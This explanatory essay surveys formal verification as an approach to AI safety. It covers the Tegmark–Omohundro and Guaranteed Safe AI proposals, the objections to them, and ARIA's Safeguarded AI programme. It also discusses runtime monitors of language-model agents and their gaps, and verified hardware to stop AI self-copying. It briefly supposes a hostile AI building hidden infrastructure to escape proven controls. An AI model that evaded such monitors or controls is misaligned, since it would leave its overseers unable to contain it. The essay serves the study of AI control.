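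P(harm, if the agent acts) ≤ P(harm, if it does nothing) + ε, for every μ in the model M

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want powerful AI to produce systems and prove that they meet human requirements, so that people need to trust only a simple proof checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the model.

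Andrew Dickson objected to this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the initial conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson found it puzzling that the leading advocates of verification mostly dismissed them.

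Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the fundamental laws governing everyday life are known. Engineering disciplines have built their own formal models and design rules on these laws. A commenter answered that engineers use local approximations based on measurement, and overbuild to compensate for what these leave out. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the details of how it freezes under pressure.

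Whether fundamental physics is complete seems to matter less than this exchange suggests. A proof about a bridge would start from an engineering model of steel and would need a limit on that model's error, just as the verified planners need a limit on the error in their rewards. Engineers can often supply such a limit for ordinary conditions. An adversary will look for ways to push the error past it, for instance by tampering with how a mill makes the steel.

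Another commenter's objection is harder to answer, because it applies even if every law is known. A proof that attacks cannot make a program misbehave has to cover every input but only that program's code, whereas a proof that the program will not damage anything else has to cover everything it can reach. The commenter imagines an old database server somewhere on the internet with an undiscovered bug that a sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. To exclude those requests, the specification would have to describe a bug nobody knows about or forbid the program to affect anything, which would make the program useless.

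seL4's integrity theorem needs no list of attacks, but it does not restrict what a program with network access does to other people's machines.

Omohundro's own aim, which is closer to the tractable kind, is to design infrastructure so that adversaries in a specified class provably cannot violate specified criteria, for example by extracting cryptographic keys. This does not require an algorithm that can verify arbitrary programs, which is impossible, because developers can choose to write programs they can verify. Verified hardware could limit how much computing power an AI system uses and whether it can copy itself. When a commenter pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in hiding, Omohundro agreed that this was a potentially huge problem. Omohundro's long-term designs require all AI systems to run under a single proven infrastructure, and the period before that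 would be the riskiest.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds sets a similar limit on what proofs can cover, estimating that proofs about biology would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write verified software, but argues that it does not replace work on AI safety and that developers who built only tools for this purpose could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

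### Specifications for today's language-model agents

Research on current agents supports the concern about specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2026, on verifying the plans of agents built on language models. Many systems automatically translate a user's instructions into a formal language. The translations are usually well formed but often don't match what the user meant, so a proof based on one can create false confidence.

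Monitoring an agent while it runs is the only approach the survey found with demonstrated use in production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. In one study the survey reviews, agents used software tools to carry out transactions, and blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. Permitted steps can still leave a job half done, for example if the agent cancels a customer's old booking and the monitor then blocks the new one. The specification has to cover the whole transaction to rule this out.

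*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk, but predicts that securing just the parts people can define formally would substantially reduce the ways an agent could exploit a system.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme, the best-funded attempt to put the idea into practice, has shifted its focus from effects in the world towards software. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple, who is now an adviser to it. According to Ammann, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the £18 million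 set aside for it into tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of physical applications, such as energy networks, though first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end.

ARIA attributes the change to AI advancing faster than it had projected, and to events refuting the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA did not cite failed proofs or inadequate world models, so the change is poor evidence for Dickson's side of the dispute. It does, however, leave the original claim without the demonstration that was supposed to support it.

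The programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The work it supports includes Keystone. ARIA is accepting more proposals for security-critical components whose main properties have machine-checked proofs, under stated assumptions about the attacker. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists the award as £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system to look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover.

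The theory projects still pursue the more ambitious goal. They are developing a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and neural networks, including systems whose probabilities are only partly known. For physical systems, Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that covers all three together. The main controller could then be an unverified neural network, if the proof shows that the monitor always hands over in time for the backup to keep the system safe. That proof would still depend on a model of the physical system. The programme ends in late 2027.
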